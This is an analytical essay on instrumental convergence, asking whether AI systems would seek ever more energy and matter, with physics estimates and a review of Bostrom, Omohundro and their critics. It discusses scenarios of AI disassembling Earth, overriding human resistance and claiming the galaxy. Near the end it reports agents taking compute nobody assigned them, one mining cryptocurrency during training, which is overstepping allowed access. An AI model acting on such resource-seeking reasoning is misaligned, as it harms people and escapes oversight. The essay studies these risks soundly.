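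*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a more general claim, known as instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate aims, including getting resources, because these aims help with so many final goals. Bostrom's strongest point is that an AI would need to build only one self-reproducing probe, whose copies could then settle much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to calculate better plans for the planet or to defend it. Because each further star would take so little extra effort, Bostrom thinks expansion could continue despite steeply declining returns.

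Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this reasoning into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, and its actions there can use up resources or produce more. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region but could run a project there that returns all the resources put into it, plus extra. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every best plan interferes with that region. If they wouldn't, some best plan still interferes, but an equally good plan may leave the region alone.

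An agent that cares about a region will still interfere with it if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there. In a toy example, the agent gets energy by scrambling ordered bits and spends it on setting other bits to 1, which is all it values. It scrambles nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it sets as many bits as it can to 1 and scrambles most of the rest, so anyone who valued the original pattern loses in both regions.

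Physics can help show which projects would yield more energy than they use. Lifting all the Earth's matter out of the planet's gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. A one-centimetre-thick shell of that matter around the Sun could collect the same amount of energy from sunlight in about a week, or in a month if it converted only a quarter of the light. These estimates leave out the energy needed for refining and manufacturing, but the shell would have plenty of time to collect that too during the Sun's lifetime.

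The theorems assume that the agent always finds the best plan, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems would have to approximate. They also acknowledge that their model treats computing power only crudely, because the agent stands outside the model's universe.

### When more computation is always better

If value is proportional to total computation, the last kilogram of matter is worth as much as the first, provided the AI can use it in a separate machine. Bostrom's example of an AI that calculates the decimals of pi forever comes close to this case. More resources always allow a better result, so the stronger theorem applies to every project that recovers the resources it uses.

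Such an AI would also want to expand quickly. Probes at 99% of light speed could reach about 13 billion light-years, and starting a year later would reduce that distance by about one light-year. The AI would lose only one part in 4.5 billion of the reachable volume, but that part contains stars with a combined mass of about 20 billion Suns.

If value grows with the logarithm of computation, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of value. The table shows this for an AI that starts with a one-gigawatt data centre and computes in proportion to its power. The last step assumes a hundred billion stars like the Sun.

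| Step | Power multiplied by | Share of the total gain if value is proportional | Factors of ten gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one gigawatt to all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 8.1 |
| From there to the Sun's whole output | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 |
| From one star to a hundred billion | 10¹¹ | nearly all | 11 |

If the value an AI places on resources grows logarithmically, more than 60% of the gain comes from within the solar system. Diminishing returns would therefore make the AI less interested in the rest of the galaxy, but they wouldn't make it leave the Earth alone while it still had few resources. Once it had the galaxy, the Sun would add only about 4 × 10⁻¹² as much value as a tenfold increase in resources, and even a slight concern for people could outweigh that.

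An AI with logarithmic value still prefers two stars to one, and it would take the second if doing so required no risk or sacrifice. But it would risk or give up less for that star than an AI with proportional value would. Suppose an AI that has the Sun's whole output could fight for the galaxy, and losing would leave it with one gigawatt. With proportional value, it would fight if its chance of winning were better than about one in a hundred billion, whereas with logarithmic value it would need a chance above 62%.

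### Tasks that can be finished

In the version of Marvin Minsky's thought experiment that Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite, an AI consumes the Earth to speed up its search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge produced a proof with Claude in November 2026 that needed only existing computers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. But Claude was working with a mathematician, so this is weak evidence about an AI whose only goal is the proof.

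Capturing all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would have added little to a blind search for that proof. Each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidates, so going from one gigawatt to that much power would allow only 27 more choices in the same time, or about three characters of text. The Sun's whole output would allow about seven. The certified proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, so an AI that wanted it would have done far better to improve its mathematics. A cleverer search might make better use of extra power by trying many approaches at once, but nobody knows by how much.

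After finding a proof, the AI might keep computing to make sure the proof was right. Bostrom describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them and test them against the specification repeatedly. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests unless some other action has higher expected value.

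How much energy the AI would seek depends on whether checking its work uses up anything it values. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its proof contains an error, and each check uses 100 kilowatt-hours and cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. If the AI counts each check as a loss of one billionth of the proof's value, it stops after eight checks, having used 800 kilowatt-hours. Making the loss a billion times smaller adds only nine checks. If the loss is exactly zero, the AI never has a reason to stop. Bostrom's argument therefore works only for an AI that gives no weight at all to further effort, because even a very small weight would lead it to stop.

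The calculation also assumes that each check can catch errors the others missed. Running the same program on a million identical chips won't reveal a flaw that all the chips share, or a mistake in how someone wrote down the theorem. An AI worried about such errors would need different methods more than it needed a star's energy. It might still want that energy if it thought an unknown error could be anywhere and had no better use for the energy.

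One possible remedy is an AI that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this may not be safe, because a plan to build a second, powerful AI that maximises would also be good enough. A finite goal would limit an AI's demand more reliably if it also limited the methods the AI could use.

### What the AI would want first

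According to Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an AI should shift resources among its parts until one more unit would help each part equally. An AI could easily improve its chips before it expands. If each operation erases ten bits, improving NVIDIA's Rubin chip to the Landauer limit would multiply computation by 4.6 million, as much as acquiring 4.6 million stars. Omohundro adds that an AI should make such improvements early, because it spends resources on each one once and benefits for as long as it exists.

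An impatient AI would prefer power to long storage. If it values a result 1% less for each year of delay, a 360,000-fold gain justifies waiting at most about 1,300 years. Waiting a trillion years for the same gain is worthwhile only if the AI discounts by less than about one part in 80 billion per year. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to discount very little, because they would face fewer dangers and could pause their minds during the wait. An AI that discounted only the time it experienced could pause for a trillion years without valuing the result any less.

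An impatient AI may still expand. Suppose a probe returns twice the resources invested in it after 50 years. At a discount of 1% a year, that return is worth about 1.2 times the investment at launch, so the AI should launch. The same would be true a hundred million years later because, as Bostrom notes, discounting shrinks the value of future investments along with future gains. But a project that takes 1,000 years to produce a return must return about 23,000 times the resources invested to break even. An impatient AI would therefore spread in short hops between neighbouring stars and would be much less willing to send probes straight to distant galaxies.

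A deadline limits how far away useful matter can be. If probes travel at half the speed of light and send their results back by radio, an AI that needs an answer in 100 years can use only the few hundred stars within 33 light-years, even ignoring the time needed to build computers there. An AI that needs an answer in an hour can't use a computer more than 3.6 astronomical units away, even if the computer already exists, because the question and answer would take too long to travel. Such an AI would want fast chips, power and cooling nearby, and would have little use for slow reversible hardware.

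Rivals give the AI a reason to claim resources before it can use them. Omohundro points out that the first to arrive can keep others out. Bostrom adds that a late starter may find nothing left to claim. He also says that an AI unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic problems that nobody fully understands. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a sleeping civilization would leave automatic guards. These guards would need energy even if the main computer were reversible, because they would have to keep taking in new observations and erasing old ones.

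But rivals needn't fight. Sandberg and colleagues argue that two mature civilizations would probably meet with nearly equal resources, and that each could make invasion pointless by threatening to destroy what the other wanted. Whether an AI should accept a treaty also depends on how it values resources. An AI with logarithmic value should accept half the galaxy if fighting for all of it carried more than about a 1% risk of ending up with one gigawatt, while one with proportional value should fight whenever its chance of winning was above one half.

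Matter also becomes easier to acquire as the AI grows and controls more energy. An AI limited to the sunlight the Earth absorbs would need about 66 million years to collect enough energy to take the planet apart, but only a week with the Sun's whole output. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth takes 42 million joules on average, compared with about eight joules for an asteroid ten kilometres across, though moving the material to another orbit takes more. A young AI with access to space would therefore probably start with asteroids.

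Life on Earth would supply an AI with little energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that living matter holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre of land, which the same land receives from sunlight in only ten days. They argue that this wouldn't protect the biosphere, because an AI that found more energy in space could still take the Earth's as well. The AI would leave the biosphere alone only if it stood to lose more than it gained by taking it. Human resistance could make the loss large enough while the AI was weak, but probably not once it was much stronger than everyone else.

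### Would reversible computing make the AI content with little?

A reversible computer needs much less energy per operation. This efficiency reduces the demand for resources of an AI with a fixed task, but it has other effects on AIs with other goals. Omohundro (2007) lists reversible computing under an AI's drive for efficiency and treats the drive to acquire resources separately.

Let a be the number of operations per joule and E the energy available, so that total computation is aE.

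| Goal | What one more joule adds | If efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as possible | a | each joule is worth twice as much |
| The logarithm of computation | 1/E | each joule is worth the same |
| A task of N operations | nothing after N/a joules | the AI needs half as much energy |

If an AI values computation in proportion to its amount, greater efficiency makes each extra unit of energy more valuable, which strengthens the case for gathering energy. Efficiency doesn't affect that case if value grows with the logarithm of computation. The amount of computation is aE, where E is energy and a is the computation done per unit of energy. Since ln(aE) = ln a + ln E, improving a leaves the gain from increasing E unchanged.

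Reversible hardware would also shift a logarithmic AI's demand from energy towards matter. Under the square-root law for reversible machines, the logarithm of the computing rate is half the logarithm of power plus half the logarithm of mass, plus a constant. Doubling either its power or its mass would therefore give the AI half the gain that doubling its power would give with irreversible hardware.

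A 2011 blog post, *Negentropy Overrated?*, argues that reversible computing makes negentropy much less important in the long run. Suppose an AI simulates an enormous civilization for a very long time and keeps only a one-terabyte document that the civilization wrote. If it uncomputes everything else, it has to produce only about a terabyte of entropy. The author adds in the comments that the total amount of computation then depends mainly on the available space and time. Reversible computing therefore makes an AI less dependent on stars, but gives it no reason to stop collecting matter.

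The post estimates that a civilization could run for 10^(10²⁵) clock cycles, neglecting other obstructions. The number is so large because a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and a reversible machine could in principle pass through all of them. Other limits would apply much sooner. A kilogram of ordinary atoms, running at Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations per second until protons might decay, would perform about 3 × 10⁸¹ operations, which is fewer than the number of states in a 271-bit memory. Over any such lifetime, twice the matter would still allow about twice as many operations. Commenters object that error correction would keep producing heat. The author agrees but expects the error rate to become extremely low.

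An AI that uses little power might still want large reserves. Suppose it wants to keep one mind running for as long as possible, on a reversible machine that uses one watt for repairs and error correction. A kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy would power the machine for about three billion years, and a trillion kilograms would power it for a trillion times as long. Reversible computing would make an AI content with few resources only if the AI wanted a limited amount of computation, or wanted it for a limited time.

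### Objections to the resource argument

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to make a billion, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. To test Bostrom's claim, Gallow imagines an AI with randomly chosen desires and asks which options it would be more likely than chance to pick. It favours options that leave less to luck, preserve its desires and keep more choices open later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources. For example, stopping to gather resources would delay an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

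This objection is weaker for an AI whose goal we already know. An AI that values only total computation gives up some computation to acquire a resource, and physics lets us estimate how much. If solar collectors generate the energy used to build them within months and last for centuries, building them is rational as well as useful. The milk example does apply to an AI that needs one answer quickly.

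Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that agents may pursue some power but asks why they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. Thorstad notes that the language model GPT-4o refused, giving moral reasons, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act with real power. But the point about several goals is a good one, and it fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, in which an agent that cares enough about a region won't interfere with it, even when doing so would advance the agent's goals elsewhere.

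Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He represents an AI's unknown goals by a randomly chosen ranking of outcomes and concludes that power is, in several precise senses, useful for most goals. However, we often can't tell which of two options gives an AI more power unless we know what it wants. An AI that keeps archives might prefer a kilogram of memory to a gigawatt, while one that forecasts storms might prefer the gigawatt. Tarsney finds the claim more useful for predicting what an AI would do if it had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. By that reasoning, we could predict more confidently that an AI would take a whole solar system, if it easily could, than whether it would choose a little more energy or a little more matter.

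Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, also objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts, the paperclip AI has a reason to run its billionth test, but on a stricter account it might not. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. If so, we should be less confident that an AI would save energy for a trillion years, since its goals might change by then.

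### How present AI agents behave

Developers have reported a few cases of AI agents using computing resources that nobody had assigned to them. In one, an agent diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency during its training. These cases don't show that an agent valued computation for its own sake. Mining produces money, and an agent may stumble on it while trying out actions in training. An agent with almost any goal might also take extra processors to finish a task sooner, or because it misjudges what its instructions allow.

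Tests of what models write have a similar weakness. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests versions of the open language model OLMo-3 on six tasks based on the supposed drives. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the study counts scores above 0.5 as signs of a drive. These scores can show whether a model reasons about gaining resources, but not why it would seek them. A more direct test would let an agent finish its task and then offer it spare processors that couldn't improve the result. If the agent kept acquiring them across many unrelated tasks, even when doing so used up something else it had been trained to value, a final goal of computing would become more plausible.
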